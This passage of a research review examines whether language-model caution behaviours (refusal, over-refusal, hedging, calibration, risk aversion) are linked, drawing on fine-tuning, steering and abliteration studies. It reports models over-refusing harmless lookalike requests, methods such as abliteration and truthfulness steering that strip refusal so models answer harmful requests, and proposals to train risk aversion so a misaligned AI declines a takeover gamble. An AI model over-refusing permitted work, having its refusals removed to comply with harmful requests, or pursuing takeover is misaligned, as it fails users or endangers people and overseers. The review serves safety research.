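The publisher's editing method seems a less likely source of the side effects, at least on TruthfulQA. *I bet abliteration's cost was sloppy implementation*, another forum post, tested a different Qwen model, Qwen3.5-27B, edited by the same publisher as the models in the Warsaw experiment. The edited model scored 7.0 points below the original on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. The author expected a more careful edit to avoid most of this loss, but the score still fell by 6.2 points. The carefully edited model refused none of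 39 test prompts, while the publisher's version refused 18%. So for this model, most of the loss occurred with either method of removing refusal. However, the post did not measure optimism, and it too lacked a comparison with an equal-sized edit unrelated to refusal.

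## Fine-tuning: does training one kind of caution move the others?

When a researcher steers a model along a direction and two behaviours change, they know what changed inside the model because they added it. Fine-tuning adjusts a large number of weights until the model gives the desired answers to a set of examples. The researcher doesn't choose how the weights change, so they don't know in the same way what changed inside the model. If the model also becomes more cautious in other ways, what it learned extends beyond the examples, but the behaviours need not have shared a representation before training.

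Suppose a developer trains a model to decline dangerous requests, and the model then also stops taking gambles. The training may have strengthened a disposition behind both behaviours. It may have taught the model to imitate a careful person, who would also avoid gambles. Or training on a few hundred similar answers may have made it choose the same option whatever the question. To rule out that last explanation, the developer needs to compare the model with a copy trained for equally long on examples unrelated to caution.

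Training a model on one kind of refusal has no consistent effect on the others. Son and colleagues found that over-refusal depended heavily on the order in which they trained two kinds of refusal. But when Cheang and colleagues trained a model to refuse questions it would otherwise guess at, it still answered most questions it was confidently wrong about.

### From ethics to risk

Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open model with little safety training, on examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers. The original model's answers mostly described it as risk-neutral. For the version trained on all three qualities, 98% of answers described it as risk-averse, and it also invested less in a gamble that would either double the money or lose it.

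*AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025), a later version of the work, measured the risk preferences of 50 models and fine-tuned five of them. The training examples came from only 178 questions, each with a good answer and a bad one. Part of the training was in safety refusal. For example, when a user asks how to make a dangerous bomb, the good answer is to decline.

In one test, the models could bet any part of $10 on a gamble with a 67% chance of losing the bet and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times as much. Each dollar bet gains

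0.33 × $2.50 − 0.67 × $1 = $0.155

on average, so a risk-neutral model should bet all $10. In another test, the models chose among six options, numbered here from 1, a sure payment of 28, to 6, an even chance of 2 or 70. They also rated their own willingness to take risks and divided money between shares and government bonds, both on a scale from 0 to 10. These are the averages for Mistral:

| Trained on | Own rating | Bet out of $10 | Option chosen | Put into shares |
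|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 6.28 | $5.65 | 4.50 | 5.84 |
| Harmless answers | 6.27 | $3.62 | 4.05 | 5.40 |
| Helpful answers | 7.02 | $4.71 | 2.00 | 6.92 |
| Honest answers | 6.03 | $3.77 | 2.00 | 6.26 |
| All three | 4.05 | $1.05 | 2.00 | 3.49 |

The version trained on all three qualities took the least risk, or tied for the least, in every test. The other versions were less consistent. Harmlessness training, the closest of the three to safety-refusal training, cut the average bet by about a third but barely changed the other measures.

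The models' descriptions of themselves were a poor guide to their choices. All four trained versions called themselves risk-averse in all 100 answers, but the version trained on helpful answers rated itself as more willing to take risks and put more money into shares than the original did. It is unclear how the original described itself, because two tables in the paper conflict. In one, it calls itself risk-neutral about 54% of the time. In the other, it calls itself risk-loving in 54 answers out of 100 and never risk-neutral.

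Ouyang and colleagues estimate that raising a model's ethics score by 10 percentage points reduces its willingness to take risks by 2% to 8%. The ethics score is the share of test questions on which the model gives the good answer. The estimate uses more than 2,000 answers per test but only five models, each compared before and after training. Mistral's average score rose from 51% to 98%, while GPT-4o's fell from 94% to 92%, so the result depends heavily on a few models. Across the wider sample, models' safety rankings accounted for only about 9% of the variation in their risk rankings.

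### Less appetite for risk, or narrower answers?

Ouyang and colleagues told each version of Mistral that it was risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse, and repeated the tests. If training had changed only the style of the model's answers, an instruction might restore its earlier risk-taking. The version trained on all three qualities bet nothing and always chose option 2, whatever the instruction. The researchers concluded that the training had created a lasting aversion to risk.

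Alternatively, the model may have become stuck on particular answers. A risk-averse model told to be risk-averse should choose option 1, which carries no risk, but this version still chose option 2. The version trained on harmless answers did switch to option 1 when told to be risk-averse. When told to love risk, it bet $9.00, slightly more than the original did under the same instruction. The version trained on honest answers bet $4.01 when told to love risk and $4.33 when told to avoid it. So caution persisted despite instructions only in versions that hardly responded to instructions in either direction.

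The researchers also tested the models' forecasts for pessimism. The models read 9,348 earnings call transcripts and predicted how each company's capital spending would change, on a scale from −1 (a substantial cut) to 1 (a substantial increase). The original Mistral averaged 0.124, the version trained on harmless answers 0.050, and the version trained on all three qualities 0.001.

The model trained on all three qualities scored exactly zero on at least half of the transcripts, whereas a pessimistic model would have predicted cuts and scored below zero. An answer of either "no change" or "no information is provided" scored zero. The second is a knowledge refusal, so training may have made the model more likely to refuse rather than more pessimistic. Training may also have corrected some excess optimism, since the scores of the versions trained on a single quality tracked companies' later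 spending more reliably than the original model's did. But the scores of the version trained on all three had no significant relation to later spending.

The other four models changed in the same way. On 500 transcripts, the original models predicted increases and the trained ones scored near zero, whether they played an investor or a manager. GPT-4o was one of the four, and its ethics score had not risen, so better ethics probably doesn't explain its change. Training the models for equally long on unrelated questions would show whether any short training run on similar answers has this effect.

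The share of sentiment questions Mistral answered correctly fell from 70% to 17%, and its score on riddles fell from 33% to 10%. This looks more like a loss of ability than the increase in pessimism that Ouyang and colleagues suggest may also have occurred.

### From small gambles to very large ones

Thornley and MacAskill (2026) propose training AI systems to be risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power, as protection in case the systems' goals conflict with their developers' goals. A risk-averse system might prefer a modest, reliable payment for cooperating to a small chance of an enormous gain from a takeover, a gamble that a risk-neutral system might take.

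Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, use the kind of utility function that Thornley and MacAskill recommend. It gives a gain of x dollars the value

u(x) = −e^(−0.01x).

Gaining nothing is worth −1, and no gain, however large, is worth more than 0. Suppose a rebellion succeeds with probability p, brings almost unlimited resources, and costs the system nothing if it fails. Its expected utility is then

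p × 0 + (1 − p) × (−1) = −(1 − p).

A sure payment of x dollars is better if e^(−0.01x) is less than 1 − p, which means

x > −100 ln(1 − p).

If the rebellion has an even chance of success, a payment of about $69 is enough. At a 99% chance, the payment has to be about $461. For a risk-neutral system with an even chance of seizing $10 billion, the payment would have to be at least $5 billion.

Developers cannot cheaply or safely train a system on real gambles with enormous stakes, so risk aversion learned from small gambles has to carry over. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does. They trained Qwen3-8B on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then offered it a choice at astronomical stakes between a safe option, labelled "Cooperate", and a risky one.

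| Method | Safe choices at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| None | about 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on worked answers | about 70% |
| Preference training on pairs of answers | 52% |
| Steering | 39% |

The effect also appeared in larger and smaller Qwen models and in Gemma and Llama models. The workshop abstract of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* gives somewhat lower rates for the two kinds of training, at 65% and 46%. The steering figure is the least certain, since according to the abstract steering performed poorly on Qwen and Gemma but better on Llama.

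Training on small gambles clearly affects choices about much larger ones, but even the best version still took the risky option about 30% of the time. If risk aversion carries over only partly from small gambles to large ones, its failure to carry over to refusal or hedging would be weak evidence that those behaviours have separate mechanisms.

The training did not significantly lower scores on a test of general knowledge. It partly carried over to decisions about computing time, lives saved and a user's money. Carryover to decisions about a user's money could be harmful, because a user who wants the highest expected return would not want the model to impose its own risk aversion.

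### Side effects of a risk-averse character

Dhoot and colleagues tried to teach models risk aversion without training them on gambles with stated odds. They put a first-person description of a risk-averse character in the prompt of one copy of a model. A second copy, without the description, responded to 960 open-ended situations, such as planning a budget or handling a technical failure. The researchers then trained the second copy to bring its word probabilities closer to those of the first. They did this with 12 versions of the description and four models, two each from the Qwen and Gemma families.

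In formats unlike the usual menu of gambles, the best versions of the two Qwen models made the intended choice in 90% and 95% of cases, compared with 46% to 57% for versions trained directly on gambles. With Gemma, direct training did as well or better. The larger Gemma also became too cautious, turning down every favourable gamble close to the intended threshold.

None of the paper's seven groups of tests measures safety refusal or hedging. The closest to refusal is a test of whether a model will leave an uncomfortable conversation, and the training hardly changed the results of that test. The training also had only small or inconsistent effects on the desire for power and for self-preservation.

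The largest consistent side effect was that all four models became less patient and more inclined to prefer a smaller reward now to a larger one later. Leng and Nguyen found the same link with steering, where pushing models towards risk aversion made them less patient. Two quite different methods have connected risk aversion with impatience in language models, which is better evidence than either result alone.

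However, the description may have taught the models to be impatient. One of its statements expresses a preference for "modest, reliable compensation" over a chance of far more, and a small immediate reward fits those words well. Dhoot and colleagues also trained models on an unrelated character, who looks after a small town's mineral collection. Only the increase in impatience beyond any increase under that character counts as an effect of risk aversion.

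Training produced more risk aversion in all four models when the description used statements of identity, such as "I am risk-averse", than when it used rules about what to do in particular situations. Models may therefore learn a general character more readily than a set of procedures. If so, training could increase several cautious behaviours together because they suit the same character, even if a researcher could still change each one separately by steering.

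#### Training on lotteries alone

Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, trained six open models to choose between lotteries in line with a given attitude to risk. One of these attitudes was strongly risk-seeking. In its standard form, the utility function they used for it values a prize of x dollars in proportion to x⁶, so a 10% chance of $100 is worth as much as a sure

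$100 × 0.1^(1/6) = $68.

A risk-neutral model would value the same chance at $10. After preference training, the models' choices between new lotteries usually matched the attitude they had learned. Showing them up to 40 examples in the prompt had little effect.

The researchers then gave several trained versions a questionnaire about financial, health, ethical, recreational and social risks. The answers about financial risks changed most. The answers about ethical risks matter here because Ouyang and colleagues found that training in ethics reduced financial risk-taking. If both depended on one disposition, training a model to seek financial risk should have made it considerably more willing to take ethical risks. The ethical answers changed less than the financial ones, which suggests that the two are at least partly separable, although a questionnaire cannot show what a model would do.

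The risk-seeking version also rated the risks as less serious. Training on preferences may therefore have changed the model's beliefs, which would make risk aversion harder to distinguish from pessimism. Or it may have changed only how the model uses a rating scale. Asking for the probability of a specific bad outcome would help to distinguish these two explanations. Wang and colleagues focused on attitudes to risk, so their main experiments do not show whether the trained models refused or hedged more.

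### From truthfulness to safety

Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) found in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* that two existing methods of making Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers more truthful both led it to comply with more harmful requests. If caution were one disposition, a model that became more careful about facts should refuse harmful requests at least as often as before.

The researchers then combined fine-tuning with steering. They trained a small addition to the model's weights on wrong answers to questions from TruthfulQA. The addition could move the activations along only one direction, which made it possible to reverse the effect and push the model towards truthful answers. They tested each strength on held-out questions and on two sets of harmful requests:

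| Push towards truthfulness | Correct answers | Unsafe answers, first set | Unsafe answers, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

Both changes were small up to a strength of 2 and large from 3 onwards. This is consistent with a shared mechanism, but strong steering can also disrupt refusal for unrelated reasons. Steering in a random direction at the same strengths would help to distinguish the two explanations.

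The push may also have made the model more willing to answer rather than more careful about facts. In Mahmoud and colleagues' example of the trade-off, the ordinary model declines a question about race and crime, while a "truthful" one answers it with statistics. All six crime rates in that answer end in 44.6 or 44.9, so they look invented.

Experiments that remove a model's refusal direction also count against a simple trade-off between refusal and truthfulness. In the forum experiment with TruthfulQA, removing it made two of three models assert more falsehoods and left the third unchanged. If refusal and truthfulness were opposite ends of one scale, all three should have become more truthful. So weakening refusal doesn't reliably improve truthfulness, even if some ways of improving truthfulness weaken refusal.

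#### Overlapping attention heads

To explain the trade-off, Mahmoud and colleagues studied attention heads, the model components that gather information from earlier tokens. They switched off one head at a time and measured how much this lowered the probabilities of a wrong answer and a right one. If the wrong answer's probability fell more, they classed the head as supporting hallucination (false claims). They used the same method with refusals and harmful answers to find heads that support refusal.

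Many of the attention heads that supported hallucination also supported refusal. Pushing the model towards truthfulness weakened both the hallucination heads and the refusal heads. Switching off the 20 heads with the strongest overlap also made the model answer more harmful requests.

That last result confirms that these heads matter for refusal, but the researchers had selected them partly for that reason. It doesn't show that their role in hallucination is related to their role in refusal. A fairer comparison would switch off 20 refusal heads that play no part in hallucination. One head can also carry several unrelated signals, so two behaviours can use the same head without using the same direction within it.

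#### Protecting refusal during training

The remedy proposed by Mahmoud and colleagues depends on separating those signals. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the outputs of the attention heads and looked in the overlapping heads for features related to refusal but not to hallucination. During fine-tuning, they removed the part of each update that would have altered these features. This applies ablation to the model's updates instead of its activations. The rest of each update is kept, so the model can still learn the new task.

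The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on common-sense questions, with and without this protection. Low-rank fine-tuning trains a small addition to the weights, while full fine-tuning is the ordinary kind:

| Version | Average score on seven tasks | Unsafe answers, first set | Unsafe answers, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.2% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 68.7% | 9.2% | 9.9% |
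| Low-rank fine-tuning | 76.4% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| Fine-tuning with protection | 75.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

The paper gives an average of 56.15% for full fine-tuning and claims a gain of about 19 points over it. But the seven scores reported for full fine-tuning average 68.7%, so the gain is about 6 points. Low-rank fine-tuning performed more like the protected version, with slightly better scores and only a few more unsafe answers. Protection made a much larger difference when 10% of the training examples contained harmful answers. Low-rank fine-tuning then produced unsafe answers to 55% of the first set of harmful requests, compared with 4% for the protected version. The protected version also used 200 harmful prompts in training that ordinary fine-tuning did not, which may explain some of its advantage.

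The remedy's success weakens the claim that truthfulness and refusal are entangled, because it shows that a model can become slightly more truthful without becoming less safe. The protected model scored 36.5% on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, compared with 34.8% for the original model, and its refusals stayed intact.

The same test raises a problem for the researchers' explanation of why harmless fine-tuning weakens refusal. They propose that such training suppresses the heads behind hallucination, which damages refusal. But low-rank fine-tuning lowered the TruthfulQA score to 33.2%, and full fine-tuning left it almost unchanged at 34.6%. Refusal weakened in both cases without a gain in truthfulness that could explain it.

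### From post-training to calibration

Training can also change how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. In 2023, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* compared GPT-4 before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On a set of multiple-choice questions, the calibration error rose from 0.007 to 0.074. The measure used the probability the model assigned to each option, so it does not show what confidence the model would have stated. Post-training covers far more than refusal, and the comparison cannot show which part raised the error.

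Rewards for correct answers are one possible cause. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0, a model loses nothing by sounding certain. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to state a confidence q with each answer and subtracted a penalty for poor calibration. The penalty is (1 − q)² for a right answer and q² for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected penalty is

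p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²,

which is smallest when q equals p. The model therefore does best by stating its true chance of being right. Ordinary reward training made calibration worse, while training with the penalty improved it without reducing accuracy. Measuring refusals and gambles before and after such training would be a good test of whether reported uncertainty can change alone.

The main side effects that these studies measured are as follows:

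| What the researchers trained | What else they measured | Did it move? |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, helpful and honest answers (Mistral 7B) | Financial risk-taking | Fell with all three qualities together, mixed results with one |
| Harmless, helpful and honest answers (five models) | Forecasts of company spending | Yes, from increases to about zero |
| Risk aversion on small gambles (Qwen3-8B) | Gambles at astronomical stakes | Yes, from about 2% to 70% safe choices at best |
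| Risk aversion on small gambles (Qwen3-8B) | General knowledge | No significant change |
| A risk-averse character (four models) | Preference for immediate rewards | Yes, rose in all four |
| A risk-averse character (four models) | Leaving uncomfortable conversations | Hardly |
| Choices between lotteries (open models) | Risk-taking outside finance | Less than financial risk-taking |
| A direction for truthfulness (Llama-3-8B) | Unsafe answers | Yes, from 0.8% to 74.8% at the highest strength |
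| Common-sense questions with refusal protected (Llama-3-8B) | Unsafe answers | Hardly, from 0.8% to 0.6% |
| General post-training (GPT-4) | Calibration error | Yes, from 0.007 to 0.074 |

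## What the findings mean for safety training and model editing

Suppose a developer trains a medical assistant to stop refusing harmless questions about drugs. If refusing requests and admitting ignorance are linked, the assistant may also start making up doses, and a test of over-refusal would show only the improvement. The link could also help, since training the assistant to refuse dangerous requests might make it more likely to admit ignorance.

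If refusing requests and admitting ignorance are separable behaviours, developers can reduce over-refusal without making the model less willing to admit ignorance. But safety training would then not make the model more cautious elsewhere, so developers would also have to train it to express uncertainty honestly. A good score on dangerous requests would be weak evidence of whether users can trust the model's stated confidence.

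### Different answers for different pairs

Existing results suggest that some pairs of cautious behaviours are entangled and others are separable. Hedging and knowledge refusal shared features in the Qwen3-4B model that Mazzaccara and colleagues studied, so training that model to hedge less could well make it admit ignorance less often. Llama-3.1-8B still produced knowledge refusals after Aaliyan removed its safety direction. The kind of intervention also matters. When Son and colleagues trained the closely related Llama-3-8B to decline questions it could not answer, it also refused harmless requests more often.

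Entangled behaviours can move in opposite directions. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) steered three small models and measured the side effects across nine areas of safety. One intervention aimed to stop models from contradicting a supplied text and to make them decline when the text did not contain the answer. It also made Llama-3.1-8B more likely to comply with harmful requests, much as the truthfulness methods that Mahmoud and colleagues tested had done in another Llama model.

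### Methods that aim at one kind of refusal

Over-refusal may depend partly on how developers word the training answers. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split the usual answer to a harmful request into a stock refusal, such as "I'm unable to assist with that request", and the reason for refusing. They trained four base models, which had no earlier training as assistants, on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests. Only the form of the answers to the harmful requests varied. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of harmful requests and two sets of harmless lookalikes, such as how to blow up a balloon:

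| Form of the training answers | Harmful requests answered | Harmless lookalikes answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reason | 2% and 2% | 39% and 41% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reason | 2% and 4% | 44% and 46% |
| Reason only | 2% and 6% | 71% and 60% |
| Reason that names the requested action | 4% and 5% | 80% and 72% |

Training on reasons alone greatly reduced over-refusal but slightly increased compliance with harmful requests. On four jailbreak tests, the models trained this way did about as well as those trained with the stock refusal.

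The polite opening contains no refusal, but most of the over-refusal remained when it was used. Much of the problem therefore seems to come from starting every answer to a harmful request the same way, which teaches the model to associate that opening with words such as "blow up". If so, correcting that association might not affect other kinds of caution. Kim and Kim did not test this, and their base models probably had few knowledge refusals to lose.

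Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, explain over-refusal by how training on one prompt affects others. Teaching a model to refuse a harmful prompt x also changes its probability of refusing another prompt x′, roughly in proportion to a similarity K:

change in P(refuse | x′) ∝ K(x′, x).

K is large for two prompts when training on either one would change the model's weights in similar ways. It was high between harmful prompts and harmless prompts that resemble them, and ordinary safety training barely changed it.

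Their remedy, contrastive refinement, adds a stage before safety training. It pushes a middle layer's activations for 500 harmful prompts away from those for 250 harmless prompts that resemble them, while the later layers stay fixed. The model then gets the usual training on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals. Qwen2.5-7B answered 71% of a set of 1,319 harmless lookalikes after this process, compared with 34% after safety training alone, and 94% of its responses to harmful prompts were safe, instead of 95%. Llama-3-8B answered 85% of the lookalikes instead of 59%, with 91% safe responses instead of 93%. But Llama seemed to lose some knowledge, as it scored 39% instead of 45% on one set of science questions.

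K could also help predict cross-effects. If K is high between harmful requests and unanswerable questions, safety training should make a model decline more of the unanswerable ones. Lu and colleagues estimated K from only 25 prompts of each type, so adding unanswerable questions would be fairly easy. They would also need a cleaner measure of refusal, because the phrases they used to track its probability include "I do not have access to", which a model might use to admit ignorance.

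Conditional steering leaves the weights unchanged and strengthens refusal only for chosen kinds of request. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) derived one direction for refusal and another for a type of prompt, such as harmful requests or requests for legal advice. They steered the model towards refusal only when the similarity between its activations and the second direction passed a threshold. In Hermes 2 Pro, refusals of harmful requests rose from 19.3% to 83.3%, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from 1.0% to 2.4%. The harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, such as naming two countries that use the euro, so the test provides little evidence about harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

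Conditional steering does not change the model's answer to a prompt that doesn't trigger it, so it cannot affect hedging or gambling in that answer. It can still have side effects on prompts that do trigger it. Siu and colleagues found that conditional steering usually reduced side effects, but the intervention that weakened Llama's refusals was conditional.

None of the three papers reports effects on hedging, calibration or risk-taking in its main results. Kim and Kim came closest by measuring how widely a model spreads its probability over possible first words. Training on reasons alone widened that spread for harmful requests and for harmless requests that resemble them, but the spread can be wide even when the model's uncertainty about the facts is low.

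### A before-and-after check

To find out what else an edit or training run has changed, a developer can measure each cautious behaviour before and after it, using prompts that differ only in the relevant respect:

| Behaviour | Matched prompts | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Safety refusal and over-refusal | How to blow up a house, and how to blow up a balloon | Share of each kind refused |
| Knowledge refusal | The same question about an invented company and a real one | Share of each kind declined |
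| Hedging | Questions on one topic that the model answers consistently or inconsistently | Doubt in the answers, leaving out refusals |
| Calibration | The same factual questions each time, with an answer required | Stated confidence minus the share of right answers |
| Gambles | The same bet with the sure amount listed first or second | Risk premium |
| Forecasts | Whether profits will rise, and whether they will fall, given the same record | Forecast chance of a fall minus its frequency in the record |

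Requiring an answer matters for calibration because a model that declines fewer questions after an edit answers harder ones, so it could look more overconfident even if its confidence on each question hasn't changed. Listing the bet first in some prompts and second in others cancels a preference for the first option, and asking about both rises and falls cancels a tendency to say yes.

The developer should use one set of prompts to choose the strength of the edit, then run the check at that strength on another set. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) chose 24 steering interventions that seemed to lower scores by at most one percentage point on each of three general tests. On new questions, only nine still had their effect and stayed within that limit, although strict statistical requirements may explain some of the failures. A check can also miss losses in abilities it does not test.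 Interventions that Raj had chosen to stay within a three-point limit on the same tests still lowered scores on a small set of mathematics problems by about 10 points on average.

A control edit shows how much change any edit of the same size would cause. Raj compared steering directions with three kinds of control: random directions of the same length, directions computed from the same examples with shuffled labels, and random directions scaled until they changed the next-word probabilities on unrelated prompts as much as the real ones did. The third is the most demanding. The real directions shifted their target behaviours by 12.4 points on average, while all three controls had almost no effect. For a training run, the control is an equally long run on examples unrelated to caution.

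### Reading the results: an invented example

Suppose a developer edits models from two families, A and B, to reduce over-refusal, and also makes a control version of each model with an edit of equal size. All figures in this table are invented. The last two columns show the difference between the edited and control versions in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Measure (invented data) | A before | A edited | A control | A: difference | B: difference |
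|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety refusal | 95% | 94% | 95% | −1 (−3 to 1) | −1 (−3 to 1) |
| Over-refusal | 40% | 15% | 39% | −24 (−29 to −19) | −20 (−25 to −15) |
| Knowledge refusal | 80% | 68% | 79% | −11 (−15 to −7) | −2 (−6 to 2) |
| Answers with hedges | 50% | 44% | 45% | −1 (−6 to 4) | 1 (−4 to 6) |
| Confidence minus accuracy | 5 | 11 | 5 | 6 (3 to 9) | −5 (−8 to −2) |
| Risk premium | 5% | 3% | 4% | −1 (−7 to 5) | 0 (−6 to 6) |
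| Forecast minus past frequency | 4 | 1 | 4 | −3 (−5 to −1) | −3 (−5 to −1) |

The edit worked in both families and cost little safety refusal. But it also made model A answer more questions about things that do not exist. To see where the interval for this cross-effect comes from, suppose the test had 400 questions. The control version alone declined 60 of them, the edited version alone declined 16, and the two versions agreed on the rest. The difference is (16 − 60)/400, or −11 points, and its standard error is

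√(60 + 16 − 44²/400) / 400 = 0.021.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about 4 points. This margin assumes the questions are independent. If many share a template, the developer should resample whole templates, as the Warsaw researcher did with whole weeks. A single control edit could also have an unusually small effect. If other control edits moved knowledge refusal by 10 points in either direction, a change of 11 points would not stand out.

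Hedging fell by 6 points in model A, but it also fell by 5 under the control edit, so removing over-refusal accounts for only about 1 point of the fall. The result for gambles is inconclusive. The interval includes a 7-point fall in the risk premium, which is more than the model's entire starting premium, so the test cannot show that risk aversion is separate from over-refusal. Testing more gambles would narrow the interval.

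Confidence moved in opposite directions in the two families, so the average change of only half a point would hide both effects. The gap between the families is 11 points, with an interval of about 7 to 15, so chance is an unlikely explanation. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) also reports that confidence rose in one family and fell slightly in the other in its Warsaw shares experiment. A developer therefore has to run the check on every family, because a result from one may not apply to another.

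A cross-effect can also be an improvement. Model A initially forecast falls 4 points too often, and the edit removed most of that excess. But with six untargeted measures in each of two families, there would be a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) that at least one of the 12 intervals excluded zero even if the edit had no side effects, assuming the tests were independent. The change in forecasts is more convincing than a single result because it was equally large in both families.

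### Why steering is a weak editing tool

Steering is useful for discovering cross-effects but less reliable for changing a model for users. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues steered Llama-2-7B on 36 behaviours in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025). Steering made the intended answer less likely for about a third of the test prompts, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across behaviours. Hedging can therefore increase on average even when many answers become more assertive.

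Steering worked more reliably when the activations for the two kinds of training example had little overlap. *What Can We Actually Steer?*, a 2025 study of 50 behaviours, found no relation between how well steering worked and the average gap between the two kinds of example. The results may be compatible, since two groups with a large average gap can still overlap if each varies widely. In a longer account, Braun attributes unreliable steering to behaviours that a straight direction fits poorly.

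The effect of steering also depends on the form of the answer. Raj chose steering strengths on two-option questions and then tested them on open-ended prompts, where another model scored refusal from 0 to 4. Steering away from refusal lowered the average score from 2.62 to 2.25, but steering towards refusal also lowered it, to 2.51.

Comparing directions cannot replace testing an edit's side effects. In 1,176 tests of how steering one behaviour affected another, Raj found a correlation of 0.29 between the cosine of the two behaviours' directions and the cross-effect, and 0.04 between their sizes when sign was ignored. A developer who chose edits with low cosines would have had little protection from large side effects.

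A plain instruction may work better than steering activations. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma models. No method of steering activations had a stronger effect than a well-written prompt without causing more side effects overall. The targets were mostly concepts for the model to express, so the result may differ for caution, but a developer should include a prompt in the check before editing anything.

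Most of the experiments on caution used models with roughly 3 to 30 billion parameters, and their results may not hold for much larger ones. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, found that steering refusal became less effective as models grew from 7 to 70 billion parameters. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) compared OLMo models with 7 and 32 billion parameters in 16 combinations of method and data. Steering worked significantly better on the smaller model in eight combinations and on the larger one in two. So if steering a large model's refusal leaves its hedging unchanged, the steering may have been too weak. It is less clear how cross-effects change with size. Siu and colleagues found similar patterns in Qwen models from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, but that range is too narrow to predict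 what happens in the largest models.

### Should developers want caution to be one disposition?

The best reason to want a general disposition toward caution is that no training set covers every danger. A model with that disposition might hold back in a situation its developers never foresaw, while a model with separate habits would do so only if the situation happened to trigger one of them. Lee and colleagues built a crude version of general caution with a rule to refuse everything outside one subject. The rule blocked requests about gambling and malware, though neither was used to build it. But a model that refuses everything unfamiliar is of little use outside its subject.

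If refusal, hedging and risk aversion all depended on one direction in the model's activations, anyone with access to the weights could remove them together. If they depended on separate mechanisms, the model might still admit what it does not know after someone disabled its safety refusals.

The case for separation is clearest for hedging, because a hedge is informative only if it depends on doubt. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are wrong, and it hedges 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. The chance that a hedged answer is wrong is then

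(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 63%.

Now suppose that on dangerous subjects the model hedges 90% of its answers, whether they are right or wrong. Its hedged answers are then wrong 30% of the time, the same rate as its other answers, so users can't use the hedge to judge whether an answer is right. Someone asking for the safe dose of a common drug needs to know whether the model is unsure of the figure, and they can't learn that from a hedge that only reflects the danger of the subject.

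A model's hedges, stated confidence and forecasts should match the evidence, and danger should not shift them. Refusing a request or declining a gamble is a choice, and a developer may reasonably want caution in such choices to spread to new cases. It would therefore make sense to link the model's responses to different dangers, but to keep its reports of its beliefs independent of those responses.

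Developers may be able to influence which behaviours become linked. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents about invented characters who each had two unrelated traits. One character, for example, was fascinated by quantum mechanics and wanted to conquer humanity. The documents alone did not make the models show either trait. After further training on only one of a character's traits, the models showed the other in 23% to 93% of answers, depending on the model and character. Models not trained on the documents never showed it. Training one of the models on a similar trait instead, such as an interest in chemistry, produced the other trait in at most 10% of answers.

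In principle, documents about a careful assistant could link refusal with honest admissions of ignorance in the same way. The before-and-after check could miss such a link, since neither trait appeared until later training. The link would also be hard to find from the activations. After Hahm and colleagues removed the overlap between the two directions, steering towards one trait still brought out the other. A model that passes the check therefore needs to go through it again after any further training, even training unrelated to caution.
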